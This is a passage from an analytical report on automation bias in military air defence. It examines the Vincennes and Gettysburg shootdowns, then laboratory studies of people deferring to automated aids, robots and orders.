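Aegis had the aircraft's correct position, speed, altitude and IFF code, but people had to work out what these meant. Kahn and colleagues write that the system had identified the aircraft as civilian, which is more than the tapes show. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that Aegis was never meant to identify types of aircraft. Its radar operators could not even judge a contact's size.

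The departure time was also ambiguous. Flight 655 was the only airliner due to leave Bandar Abbas that morning, and the crew had the timetable, but an F-14 from the same airfield had begun a patrol at about 10:30 on three of the previous four days. The aircraft's behaviour was better evidence. One officer noticed that it was climbing and told Rogers and the adviser that it might be a commercial flight. Rogers acknowledged him, but nobody followed it up.

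The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who managed the track picture, then began announcing at every break in the conversation that the aircraft was descending and speeding up. By the end he was shouting. His own console would have shown the aircraft climbing steadily. Fogarty suggested that he had either confused altitude with range, which was falling, or called out ranges that others mistook for altitudes.

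A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who arrived after the hearings had closed, attributed the coordinator's mistake to "scenario fulfillment". They argued that once he believed an F-14 was attacking, he unconsciously misinterpreted incoming data to fit that belief. The belief was plausible because intelligence had warned of an attack around the Fourth of July, F-14s had just moved to Bandar Abbas, and an Iraqi jet had hit the frigate *Stark* the year before. The coordinator also thought the officer in the air-defence post was weak, and seems to have stepped in to compensate.

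The explanation is plausible but hard to test, because it would fit almost any misreading that made the aircraft look more dangerous. Psychologists who testified to the House Armed Services Committee that October were more critical of the Navy. They argued that people under stress predictably see what they expect, and that the designers of such systems should plan and test for it. Their view is more useful because every crew will have expectations, and a navy can test whether a display corrects them.

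A change of track number may have added to the confusion. *Vincennes* first numbered the airliner 4474. The frigate *Sides*, about 18 miles away, tracked it as 4131, and both ships came to use 4131. Three minutes later, a British ship used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away. An operator on *Vincennes* called up 4474 for five seconds, when that track's recorded speed was 448 knots. The airliner was flying at about 360 knots at the time, but the identification supervisor later remembered 445.

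Fogarty ruled out a mix-up on the data link because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, but somebody could still have looked up the old number by mistake. The similar speeds only suggest that this happened, and the other aircraft's altitude of 11,900 feet cannot explain why several people remembered about 7,800 feet.

### Correct data that the deciders did not use

Kahn and colleagues treat the *Vincennes* shootdown as a case of bias against automation. The outcome fits that description, because the crew acted on human reports that contradicted correct machine data. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied solely on the system's information.

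There is little sign, however, that anyone read the data and disbelieved them, which is what the word "rejection" suggests. The adviser never looked at the console directly in front of him, where a glance would have shown that the aircraft was climbing. He passed on the report of a descent because it came from people he had worked with, and he testified that "I had no reason to doubt them". This is close to automation bias, except that he trusted sailors instead of a machine. He relied on a normally dependable source and skipped an easy check. The false F-14 label also began with a machine reading that the identification supervisor trusted too much.

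The adviser largely met the four conditions for questioning the report. He had a few seconds to spare, accurate data that did not depend on what his colleagues were saying, long experience with the system, and a captain who would listen to him. He still did not question it. Rogers, the captain, was in a worse position to question it. He had full authority but little practice in reading a console, and his own display was set to follow the gunboats.

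The display design was partly to blame. None of the four large screens used by the captain and his senior officers could show altitude in real time, though Fogarty considered altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft had no hostile intent. To find it, an officer had to check a smaller read-out, where it was one of about ten items. Crowe wanted the large screens to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

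The large screen also showed the airliner's route as a single line, although the air corridor was 20 miles wide. Flight 655 was well within the corridor, a little over three miles from the centre, but Rogers counted that distance against it because other airliners had kept to the middle. So many people had plugged into the headset channel that the crew had to switch between two circuits.

Fogarty nevertheless judged that Aegis had performed excellently and "functioned as designed". He also recommended that the Navy consider putting altitude on the large screens and find a way to make the IFF indicator follow the selected track. These recommendations are consistent with his judgment only if "Aegis" means the radar and computers but not the displays people use to work with them.

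The officials who reviewed the case disagreed about whether the false report of a descent mattered. Crist thought this last report from the adviser might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that it alone would have settled the issue, because the aircraft was still approaching, had not answered and had come from a military airfield. He argued that even without the F-14 label, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way.

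The timing partly supports Crist. Rogers had told his superiors that he would fire at 20 miles, but he held back at that range because the ship had detected no fighter radar. He fired less than two minutes later, about 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent. But the aircraft was also approaching ten miles, and his missiles would be less effective inside that range, so he may have felt that he had to decide with or without that report. If Crowe is right, the standing instruction had in effect settled the matter at take-off, which would be a stronger criticism of the Navy than anything he wrote about the crew.

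The crew of *Sides* had much the same data and interpreted it more accurately. Several sailors saw the aircraft climbing with a civilian-looking IFF code. One took it for a regular passenger flight, and another remembered people shouting about a commercial aircraft. An officer judged that it was no threat to his ship and turned his attention elsewhere. However, *Sides* was not in a gunfight, and the aircraft was not heading for it. *Sides* was also not deciding whether to fire, and had just come under the tactical control of *Vincennes*. Fogarty's timeline contains no message in which *Sides* disputed the cruiser's identification.

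Fogarty found no negligence. Crist gave one officer an administrative censure, but Defence Secretary Frank Carlucci had it withdrawn, as the Department of Defense papers record.

### *Gettysburg*, December 2024

In December 2024 *Gettysburg* was responsible for the air defence of the carrier *Harry S. Truman* and its accompanying ships. The group had gone to the Red Sea to fight the Houthis, the movement that controls much of Yemen. On the night of 21 to 22 December, hours after the carrier's first strikes, the Houthis responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the crew had expected. *Gettysburg* shot down one of a wave of F/A-18s returning to the carrier, according to The Washington Times (2025).

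The Navy released its 152-page investigation in December 2025 with many passages blacked out. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes its findings on the ship's equipment. Link 16, the radio network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had degraded over several weeks. The IFF system failed intermittently and in several ways, sometimes displaying old replies and sometimes failing to match replies to the tracks that the ships shared.

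Reports of these faults did not travel properly up the chain of command, and the sailors on watch that night did not know the IFF was not working. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the shootdown. A radar aircraft overhead had trouble with its own radar.

The plan for the night was also unclear. Air Force Times reports that the air wing's air-defence briefing did not reach every unit involved, and that *Gettysburg*'s captain, Justin Hodges, had not fully approved it in his air-defence role. When the Houthis attacked, the carrier's staff switched more strike jets to defending the ships. Hodges told investigators that this surprised him, and he called his superiors to voice concern. Link 16 was down for about three hours that evening. By the time the last jets came back, people on *Gettysburg* believed all friendly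 aircraft had landed.

Two F/A-18s were still in the air, and *Gettysburg*'s system had classified them as "unknown" instead of "friendly". The ship's crew mistook the first for a cruise missile and fired. About a minute later they fired at the second. The first jet's two airmen watched the missile turn towards them and ejected just before it hit. The second jet's crew lit their afterburners and kept their hands near the ejection handle, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them. *Gettysburg* also targeted a third jet but did not fire.

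Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The strike group's military lawyer noticed that a track the crew had called a missile now carried a friendly symbol. But the battle watch captain, who oversaw operations, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. Both missiles had left within about a minute, so only a very fast order could have prevented the second launch. The delay mattered more for the third jet and any others still trying to land.

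### What an unanswered query was worth

Not knowing whether the IFF worked was especially dangerous because a missing reply is much weaker evidence that a track is hostile when the equipment is faulty. Let f be the share of approaching tracks that are friendly, and m the chance that a friendly aircraft's reply fails to appear. If enemy missiles never reply, the chance that a silent track is friendly is f × m ÷ (f × m + 1 − f). The figures below are invented for illustration.

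| Share of approaching tracks that are friendly | IFF misses 1 friendly aircraft in 50 | IFF misses 1 in 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 33% |
| 90% | 15% | 82% |

A crew can reasonably treat a track that does not reply to IFF as an enemy if they think the IFF works and half of the approaching tracks are hostile. But if the IFF is missing every other reply while jets are returning to their carrier, the same track is probably a friend. *Gettysburg*'s crew wrongly believed that the IFF was working and that the jets had landed, and the "unknown" symbol would not have corrected either belief.

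This was overreliance. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that investigators faulted people up and down the chain of command for missing warning signs, failing to voice concerns and relying too much on the ship's technology. The sailors on watch had no specific reason to doubt the equipment, but several other people did. Some watchstanders had seen the IFF fail repeatedly during the cruise, and the strike group had left the faults largely unaddressed.

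The ship had also spent little time with the aircraft it was protecting. It had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days, and had rejoined it in the Red Sea three days before the shootdown. A strike group official told investigators that two days of joint training had been too short for the ships to find out what didn't work and try something else.

The investigators put most of the blame on Hodges. They found that his decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available to him, that he had low situational awareness, and that his team could not help him regain it. They also wrote that people at several levels could have prevented the shootdown. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, accepted some responsibility. He wrote that a proper assessment of the accumulated risks "would have inspired a questioning attitude"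 and better support for the ship. Another captain relieved Hodges in January 2025, and the Navy has not published the disciplinary measures it took.

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's short public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists three contributing causes: too little integrated training, a "lack of forceful backup" on the cruiser, and poor cohesion across the group. Forceful backup means that subordinates speak up when they think a superior is making a mistake. The summary does not mention the IFF or the data link, so someone who read only that page would conclude that the crew had failed without learning that their equipment had failed too.

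The Navy still treated the equipment as a serious problem. Officials told reporters that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown on correcting faults in Aegis. It also began 15 training initiatives. The IFF problem explains why the friendly jets did not show up as friendly, but other ships had the same problem, so it cannot by itself explain why this crew fired.

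### Do the Army and the Navy trust their machines differently?

In a study published in November 2024, a month before the *Gettysburg* shootdown, Kahn and colleagues argue that the Army and the Navy use similar machines in very different ways. The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. In the Navy, several qualified sailors work on identifying each track, and training documents stress that the responsibility is theirs. Kahn and colleagues describe the Army as biased towards the system and the Navy as biased towards the human. They also warn, citing *Vincennes*, that the Navy's approach does not remove the risk.

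The *Gettysburg* case supports the study's main point that an organisation's habits shape how its people use a machine. The ship had faults that its operators had not heard about, and it had barely worked with its carrier group. Neither problem was in the classification software, and the Navy could have addressed both before the first Houthi missile appeared.

The case offers much less support for the contrast between the services. By the study's account, Navy crews should be the sceptical ones, and they had been warned in the service's own 1991 manual that IFF equipment might be faulty. Thirty-three years later, investigators found that a Navy crew had relied too much on that equipment. Crews need to know when IFF is failing, not only that it can fail. The investigators also treated the shots as the captain's decision. The Navy had kept a person in charge of firing, as its doctrine prefers,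 but that person was working from the same false picture as everyone else.

The study's evidence for the contrast is thin. It rests mainly on manuals and one notorious episode for each service, and manuals show what a service tells its people to do, which may differ from what they do. *Vincennes* does not fit the Navy's reputation for careful qualification very well. The officer in the air-defence post had not completed the qualification standard for it, although Rogers had certified him. The ship had left for the Gulf five days after receiving its orders and missed two exercises meant to prepare crews for the region. In one large air exercise on the way, its crew distinguished attackers from other aircraft mainly by using an encrypted IFF mode, which identifies friendly military aircraft but cannot distinguish an airliner from an enemy fighter.

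The services' similarities seem more informative than their differences. The Patriot batteries in 2003 and *Gettysburg* in 2024 were defending against missiles among many friendly aircraft, with poor links to the people who knew where those aircraft were. Both services already had evidence that their identification equipment was unreliable. The Army may well have encouraged more trust in automation than the Navy, but two or three shootdowns are too few to show that this made Army crews more likely to fire on friendly aircraft.

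### What inquiries leave out

Official inquiries provide unusually detailed evidence about a few minutes in which everything went wrong, but much less about how often things go right. Suppose that crews accept a system's label without checking it in nine engagements out of ten, and that checking makes no difference. Inquiries would still find unchecked acceptance in about nine shootdowns out of ten. To learn whether the habit is dangerous, researchers would have to count the uneventful nights too, and compare how often crews fire wrongly when they check the label and when they don't.

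Fogarty's report contains a rare partial count of this kind. In the month before the shootdown, US ships in the Gulf issued 150 radio challenges to aircraft, including 125 to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. The report mentions no shot at any of them. So crews regularly faced suspicious aircraft and held their fire, and no inquiry studied how they did it. By the end of 2024, Houthi forces had tried to attack Navy forces in and around the Red Sea more than 200 times, but there is no public tally of the friendly tracks that crews correctly refused to engage.

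Hindsight affects how investigators judge people, and the two Navy inquiries used different standards. Fogarty judged Rogers by the information he had and used, much of which was false, and found that he had acted prudently. The *Gettysburg* investigators judged Hodges by all the information available to him and found that he had not. Under the later standard, Fogarty would have had to ask why Rogers did not learn what his own ship's computers held. The verdicts are therefore weak evidence about which captain made the worse decision. The Navy did not blame Rogers, who had killed 290 people, while everyone *Gettysburg* fired at survived.

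The factual record of both shootdowns has important gaps. The tapes from *Vincennes* captured the button presses of many operators, but not those of Rogers, his adviser or the tactical action officer, because nobody could extract data from their display consoles. What those three looked at is known only from their own accounts, and some of the crew's memories were wrong. One supervisor remembered the aircraft at 7,800 feet, six miles away, but what passed through that height was wreckage, 33 seconds after the missiles hit. Without the tapes, the investigators would have had to rely on witnesses who sincerely remembered a diving fighter. The Navy redacted many of the conclusions about *Gettysburg*, so outsiders cannot tell how the investigators weighed the faulty equipment against the captain's judgement.

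First accounts are even less reliable. Soon after the 1988 shootdown, Crowe told the public that the aircraft had been flying at more than 500 miles per hour, diving between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, and outside its normal corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared these statements with Fogarty's findings, which contradicted all of them. Crowe's figures appear to have come from the *Vincennes* crew, who had reported a descending aircraft at 7,800 feet and 445 knots (512 miles per hour). The crew's misperception became the official version before analysts had read the tapes containing the correct numbers.

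The same caution applies to the three F-15Es lost over Kuwait in March 2026, because accounts of who shot them down conflict. If a missile battery did, this might be another case of a crew trusting a wrong classification, but if a fighter pilot did, automation might have had little to do with it. The official attribution to Kuwaiti air defences is too vague to support either account.

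## Laboratory experiments on deferring to machines

An experimenter can give one group an imperfect aid, give another group none, and compare how many errors each makes. Investigators of a disaster cannot observe how the same crew would have done without the machine. Aviation psychologists began running such experiments in the 1990s, mostly with students.

### Monitoring with and without an aid

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes the best-known comparison of people working with and without an automated aid. Eighty undergraduates sat at a simulated flight display and used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also had to watch a map and four gauges, and press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge went into the red. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. Out of 100 events,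 the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Skitka had told its users that the aid could fail but that the map and gauges were always right.

Students with the aid overlooked an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Errors of commission were more common. Students followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

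The group with the aid still did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 against 83.7. It got about eleven more right on the 88 events that the aid handled correctly and about six fewer on the other twelve. The aid was therefore worth having if each error it caused did less than about 1.8 times as much harm as each error it prevented. That makes it worthwhile for a button-pressing task. In air defence, the two kinds of error might be a missile that gets through and an airliner shot down, and laboratory experiments cannot determine how to weigh one against the other.

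### Pilots and drone controllers

Professionals make the same errors. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) recounts a 1992 flight simulation by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and two colleagues, in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three-quarters of the pilots using it did so, compared with a quarter of those using a traditional checklist. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues later tested pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits in simulated flights that allowed both kinds of error. The more experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission.

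Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot, extended this research to military decision aids. Cummings and Mitchell had operators supervise several drones at once. Operators whose software used "management by exception", which is close to what this reference calls veto control, showed evidence of automation bias. Those who became overloaded used two very different management strategies, with varying success. Cummings had also tested a simple mock-up of a decision aid for redirecting the Navy's Tomahawk missiles in flight, and found that more automation did not necessarily improve the controllers' performance.

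### Why people stop checking

One explanation is that people stop looking at the raw data, and another is that they look at it but give the machine's version more weight. Skitka tried to separate the two with a written scenario in which 70 students imagined flying an aircraft that had just shaken with a loud bang. The computer indicated a fire in one engine, while the gauges indicated that the other was failing. Each student chose which engine to shut down 18 times, and each time Skitka stated how reliable the computer and the gauges were. Students generally chose the more reliable source, and split about evenly when the two were equally reliable. A similar scenario about a car, with 69 other students, found no average preference for the computer either.

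Skitka concluded that errors of commission come mainly from failing to look at the other evidence. The inference is indirect, because participants in these scenarios did not have to search for information, and working crews seldom have an accurate reliability figure available.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, had 88 engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. An aid diagnosed each fault and carried out the repair once the student confirmed it. Students had to click on the relevant readings to check a diagnosis, so the computer logged what they looked at. At the end of the session, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and eleven students accepted it.

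Six of the eleven students had not opened all the readings they needed. The other five had, but four of them could not recall the readings correctly. Three of these four remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the wrong diagnosis, when the flow had been much lower. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and accepted its diagnosis anyway. Manzey and colleagues call the behaviour of the four "looking-but-not-seeing". It resembles the mistake of the *Vincennes* petty officer who kept announcing a descent while his own console would have shown a climb. A log showing that an operator opened the right page is therefore poor evidence that the operator checked the information on it.

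A longer run of correct diagnoses did not make the students more likely to accept a wrong one. Among those who had never seen the aid fail, six of 22 accepted the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones (half an hour of use), and three of 22 did so after twenty (two hours). The students' trust did rise as the aid performed well, and after one early failure it took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Months of correct diagnoses might still make operators less careful, because each one rewards an operator who did not check it.

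According to *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (Jackson, Sato and colleagues, 2026), earlier research found that false alarms and misses affect operators' behaviour differently, but did not establish whether this is because one is easier to notice or because they damage trust in different ways.

People may also defer to machines because they hand over responsibility along with the task. In Skitka's first experiment, students who felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility followed more wrong instructions, with a correlation of 0.66. But they reported this feeling after the task, so some may have been explaining errors they already suspected they had made.

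### Showing the situation or recommending an action

Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots flew a simulator through icing conditions. One aid showed only where ice was forming, so pilots had to work out how to respond, while the other also recommended a response. Both aids helped when they were right, but when they were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, and the one that recommended a response did more harm. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman found a similar pattern in simulated command-and-control decisions, where wrong advice did the most damage when it named a single best option.

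In a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, Onnasch and colleagues looked for a trade-off between routine performance and performance when automation fails. On a rank correlation scale from −1 to 1, more automation went with better routine performance (0.51) and with worse performance when the automation broke down and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34). Six of the experiments compared aids that only analysed the situation with aids that also helped to choose the action. In those six, the correlations were 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown.

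The last figure is less conclusive than it looks because only two of the six experiments measured how well people took over after a breakdown, and both came from the Berlin laboratory where Manzey and Onnasch worked. A breakdown is also easier to notice than a wrong answer from a system that seems to be working. In an earlier experiment in the 2012 paper, with 56 students, only the most automated aid made it harder to return to manual control, but overreliance appeared regardless of the degree of automation.

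Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the meta-analysis selected its studies reasonably, but they doubt that such data can predict performance in a fairly complex system. They think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and would rather develop design principles from research in complex settings.

Moderately good evidence suggests that showing status instead of a recommendation is a sensible default. It would not have saved the Tornado, because the symbol on the Patriot crew's screen was itself a status display, and it was wrong.

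### Which remedies worked

Skitka's second experiment used 144 students, 48 working alone and the rest in pairs. In each pair, one student flew while the other helped monitor and did multiplication problems to simulate a co-pilot's other duties. One group had ordinary training and was told they could verify the aid's instructions. A second group was told they must verify them, and a third also learned about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. Half of all students saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction.

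| Remedy | People tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A second crew member | Skitka: 144 students | No significant effect on either kind of error |
| The word "Verify" on the display | The same students | No significant effect |
| Telling people they must verify | The same students | No significant effect |
| Teaching people about both kinds of error | The same students | 2.59 of 6 wrong instructions followed, against 3.84 after ordinary training; no effect on omissions |
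| Letting people see the aid fail | Manzey and colleagues: 88 engineering students | 4.5% accepted a later wrong diagnosis, against 20.4% |
| Making people accountable | Mosier and colleagues: pilots | No significant effect |

An on-screen warning is easy to add, so a hurried designer is most likely to choose it, but it had no effect in this experiment. Adding a second person didn't help either, which raises doubts about whether Patriot's two-person crews protect against automation bias. The extra arithmetic assigned to Skitka's co-pilots may have kept them from helping much, but a real second operator also has other duties.

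Letting students see the aid fail worked best. Students who had met one wrong diagnosis early on later opened 97 per cent of the readings they needed, compared with 92 per cent for the others, and they kept this up even as their trust recovered. The error rates come from small numbers (two students out of 44 against nine), and both failures happened in the same session, so the experiment doesn't show how long the effect lasts. Still, Patriot crews lacked this kind of practice before the 2003 invasion.

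The evidence on accountability is mixed. Mosier's pilots did not improve when the experimenters made them accountable, although pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more. This may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in 2000 that students made fewer errors when they expected to justify their overall performance or their accuracy. The experimenters may have had less effect on the pilots because pilots already answer for their flying every day.

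### Explanations

In *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, a presentation on nuclear regulators' use of AI, Stein (2026) argues that explanations meant to help people catch a machine's errors can make those errors harder to catch. Stein cites clinicians whose diagnostic accuracy remained 9.1 percentage points below normal when a biased AI came with explanations. In Stein's view, the explanations persuaded the clinicians instead of exposing the error.

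The figure matches an experiment that Jabbour and colleagues published in 2023, in which 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed patients with breathing failure. The biased AI alone lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points. Adding explanations recovered about two points, which was not statistically significant, so the explanations did not make things worse. Each explanation was an image that highlighted the parts of a chest X-ray on which the AI had relied. Clinicians could have seen from it that the AI was using the wrong features, but most of the time they evidently did not. The finding that explanations failed to help is therefore better supported than the claim that they persuaded people.

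An AI's explanation comes from the same system as its error, so it is not independent evidence. It can still help a reader who knows enough to recognise a bad reason, but expertise protects only partly against error. Stein reports that trainee doctors' accuracy in reading heart traces fell from 57 to 48 per cent when they used a manipulated tool. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which wrong AI suggestions lowered the accuracy of radiologists at every level of experience.

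Stein's first recommendation is that reviewers form their own view before seeing the machine's output. This guards against reviewers considering only the machine's answer, but people can also form a view and then drop it.

### An adviser that disagreed at random

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested deference to a robot in a simulated drone war. The researchers reminded participants that mistakes could kill children, then showed them eight greyscale images of possible targets for 650 milliseconds each, with a symbol marking each target as enemy or ally. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall whether the target was an enemy or an ally. After they answered and rated their confidence, a humanoid robot agreed or disagreed. They then answered again and chose whether to fire a missile.

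Participants did not know that the robot's feedback was random. It disagreed with them half the time, whether or not they were right. In the first experiment, with 135 people, participants changed their answer 58.3 per cent of the time when the robot disagreed and about 1 per cent of the time when it agreed. After disagreement, they went against their original answer in 61.9 per cent of decisions about whether to fire. Their first answers were right 72.1 per cent of the time, but when the robot disagreed, the accuracy of their final answers fell to 53.8 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

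Participants still used some judgement. They gave up an estimated 72 per cent of their wrong answers and 53 per cent of their correct ones, assuming their first answers were as accurate in those trials as in the rest. People who kept their answers had been more confident at the start (66 on a scale of 100, against 49 for those who changed them). Participants were also more reluctant to change an answer from ally to enemy than from enemy to ally.

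Whether the robot stood in the room or appeared on a screen made no difference to participants' decisions. In a second experiment, with virtual robots, participants trusted the most human-looking robot slightly more than the least human-looking one.

Holbrook and colleagues say they did not mean the task to resemble how armed forces identify targets. The task tested memory, and participants could not check the images again once they had gone. They had time to decide and complete authority over the missile, but only a fading memory as evidence. The result is most relevant to operators who have glimpsed something on a feed and cannot go back to it.

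### From advice to orders

Holbrook's robot told participants that the decision was theirs, whereas Stanley Milgram studied instructions that left no such choice. In his experiments at Yale in the early 1960s, an experimenter told volunteers to give a man stronger and stronger electric shocks whenever he answered a question wrongly. The shocks were fake, and the man was in on the experiment. In the first version that Milgram published, 26 of 40 volunteers went on to the last switch, marked 450 volts.

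Obedience depended heavily on who gave the orders and from where. Only about a fifth of volunteers continued to the strongest shock when the experimenter telephoned his instructions, and the proportion was similar when the orders came from a man who seemed to be another volunteer. In a shabby office building with no visible link to Yale, nearly half still obeyed to the end.

The neuroscientist Emilie Caspar has studied how orders affect the people who carry them out. People tend to judge the interval between an action and its effect as shorter when they feel that they caused the effect. In experiments that Caspar and colleagues published from 2016 onwards, people who acted under orders judged that interval to be longer than people who chose freely did, which suggests that they had a weaker sense of having caused the effect.

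*What Happens in Our Brain When We're Given Questionable Orders?* (Lehmann, 2025) describes a later study from the Université libre de Bruxelles, in which 19 officer cadets and 24 civilians gave another person mild shocks while a scanner recorded their brain activity. Sometimes they decided for themselves and sometimes they followed orders. Both groups had a weaker sense of agency when following orders, and the researchers found no difference between the groups. With so few participants, the study could have reliably detected only a large difference, of roughly 0.9 standard deviations. The cadets were also training to be officers, who learn to take responsibility, so the result may not extend to weapon crews, many of whom are not officers. Axel Cleeremans, a co-author of the study, pointed to earlier work that linked low military rank with a weaker sense of agency. Feeling less responsible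 also does not necessarily make someone more likely to obey.

A person gave the orders in all of these experiments, but in a 2013 study by Derek Cormier and colleagues at the University of Manitoba, a toddler-sized humanoid robot gave them to some participants. The participants did the very dull task of renaming computer files by hand, and whenever they tried to stop, the robot or a human experimenter urged them to continue. Twelve of the 14 people under the human experimenter kept going to the end of the 80-minute session, compared with six of the 13 under the robot. Some argued with the robot or suggested that it was broken, but carried on anyway. Almost half is a lot of people to obey such a small machine, but renaming files harms nobody, and the sample was tiny.

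### Does a machine have authority of its own?

The word "authority" covers both being believed, as an expert is, and being obeyed, as a commander is. A machine can earn belief through its record. Holbrook and colleagues argue that the robot in their experiment had authority in the first sense, because participants who rated it as more intelligent were more likely to follow it. But participants gave those ratings after the task, when those who had changed a decision about killing because of the robot's advice had a motive to call it intelligent.

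Obedience differs from automation bias because people can obey an instruction they think is wrong. Cormier's robot had no rank and could not punish anyone, but the staff of a university laboratory had set the task and put the robot in charge. Milgram's variations likewise suggest that people responded to both the institution and the scientist's presence. A man without standing in the experiment got much less obedience than the scientist did, and removing Yale's name reduced obedience less than removing the scientist from the room did.

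Machines therefore probably get most of their authority from the people who appear to be backing them, although nobody has shown this directly. A good test would keep the machine and its instructions the same and change only who appeared to be backing the machine. Serving personnel also do not seem to grant machines every kind of authority, since participants in a military field study, *Robots in the moral loop*, often doubted that a robot adviser understood right and wrong.

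In war, one kind of authority can exist without the other. The day after a Patriot battery killed Lieutenant White, its crew still had permission to shoot at what the screen showed, but they no longer believed the screen was accurate. An operator who doubts the machine may instead be under orders to follow it, in which case more evidence against its output will not free the operator to refuse.

### Bias or reasonable reliance?

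Deference is a bias only if people should have behaved differently, and checking less can sometimes be the better policy. Suppose an aid is wrong one time in ten and its operator catches eight of every ten errors. Two errors in every 100 outputs will get through. If a better aid is wrong one time in 100 and the operator stops checking altogether, only one will get through, so the operator and machine together are more accurate even though the operator is less vigilant.

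Jovchevski and colleagues define automation bias more narrowly. They count following a wrong output as automation bias only if evidence against it was available and the operator's workload left a reasonable chance to look at it. They call the bias weak when an operator fails to consult contrary evidence within easy reach, and strong when the operator is aware of that evidence but follows the machine anyway. They liken weak bias to negligence, and argue that operators who show strong bias give up part of their agency and fail in their duty to exercise judgement when the stakes are high.

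The classic results still count as bias under this definition. Skitka's students had the correct gauge on the screen and knew that the gauges were always right, so following the aid against them was a mistake by any standard. But the definition also suggests that the form of bias that most troubles the philosophers is uncommon, since only one of Manzey's eleven students knowingly overrode the readings. The four who checked the readings without noticing the conflict fit neither category well, because they were not negligent in the ordinary way but did not knowingly override the evidence either.

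Holbrook's participants are harder to classify. Suppose that a person is right with probability p and the robot with probability q, that their errors are independent, and that there are only two possible answers. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the chance that it is the person is

p(1 − q) ÷ [p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)].

When a person and a robot disagree, the person is more likely to be right than wrong if they are more accurate than the robot, so people should change their answer only if they think the robot is more accurate than they are. Someone who is right 72 per cent of the time should defer to a robot that is right 90 per cent of the time, because the person would be right in only about 22 per cent of their disagreements. If the robot answers at random, the person's chance of being right in a disagreement stays at 72 per cent.

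Participants did not know either number. They felt unsure of their own memory, and the researchers had introduced the robot as a fallible partner programmed to process images, so changing an answer was not foolish. Firing is harder to defend, because a person who has just seen an ally and then hears an adviser of unknown quality disagree has good reason to withdraw. The simulation allowed participants to withdraw, but some of them launched the missile.

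### What students can show about trained crews

These experiments assigned participants at random, which no inquiry can do. The students with Skitka's aid differed from the others only by chance, so the aid made them overlook events. They also had not spent years in an organisation that taught them to trust its equipment. A culture like that of the Patriot units may well make overreliance worse, but the experiments show that people can over-rely on a machine within an hour of first using it.

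These experiments can't be used to estimate how often a Patriot or Aegis crew will accept a machine's mistake, because the rate varies widely even between similar laboratory tasks. In earlier studies with much the same life-support simulation, between 21 and 75 per cent of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis. The machines in the experiments also failed far more often than a fielded weapon's software would be expected to. Skitka's aid, for example, was wrong on 12 events in 100.

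Students have little reason to make the effort of checking, because they get their course credit or 70 euros even if they miss an error. A military crew has stronger reasons both to check and to act quickly, since a wrong shot can kill friendly forces and a delay of a few seconds can get the crew killed. It is hard to say whether this would make crews check more or less than students do. The effect of training is also uncertain, because practice teaches operators what a wrong output looks like but also gives them hundreds of hours in which the machine was right.

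*The AI Danger In the Making* (2026), a statement from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, the largest professional body in this field, relies on decades of such research. It urges Congress to prohibit AI in defence and other critical work unless developers build in safeguards and test, among other things, whether the system helps its overseers detect and respond to its errors. The results from pilots and doctors support the demand for testing because they show that professional training does not remove the problem. They are also a reason to test the system with the crews who will use it, since those crews' error rate cannot be inferred from studies of undergraduates.

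Rank is the most complete omission in the student experiments. Students could ignore the aid in Skitka's experiment without disobeying anyone, and those who walked out of Cormier's robot experiment went home early. None of them had a superior who had told them to trust the machine and would write their next performance report.

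## Experiments with soldiers and officer cadets

Several teams have run experiments on serving personnel and officer cadets to find out whether military training makes people better at questioning a machine or readier to go along with it. In the largest, participants were warier of an AI than of human intelligence officers, nearly the opposite of what one would expect from the Patriot shootdowns.

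### Cadets and civilians identify aircraft

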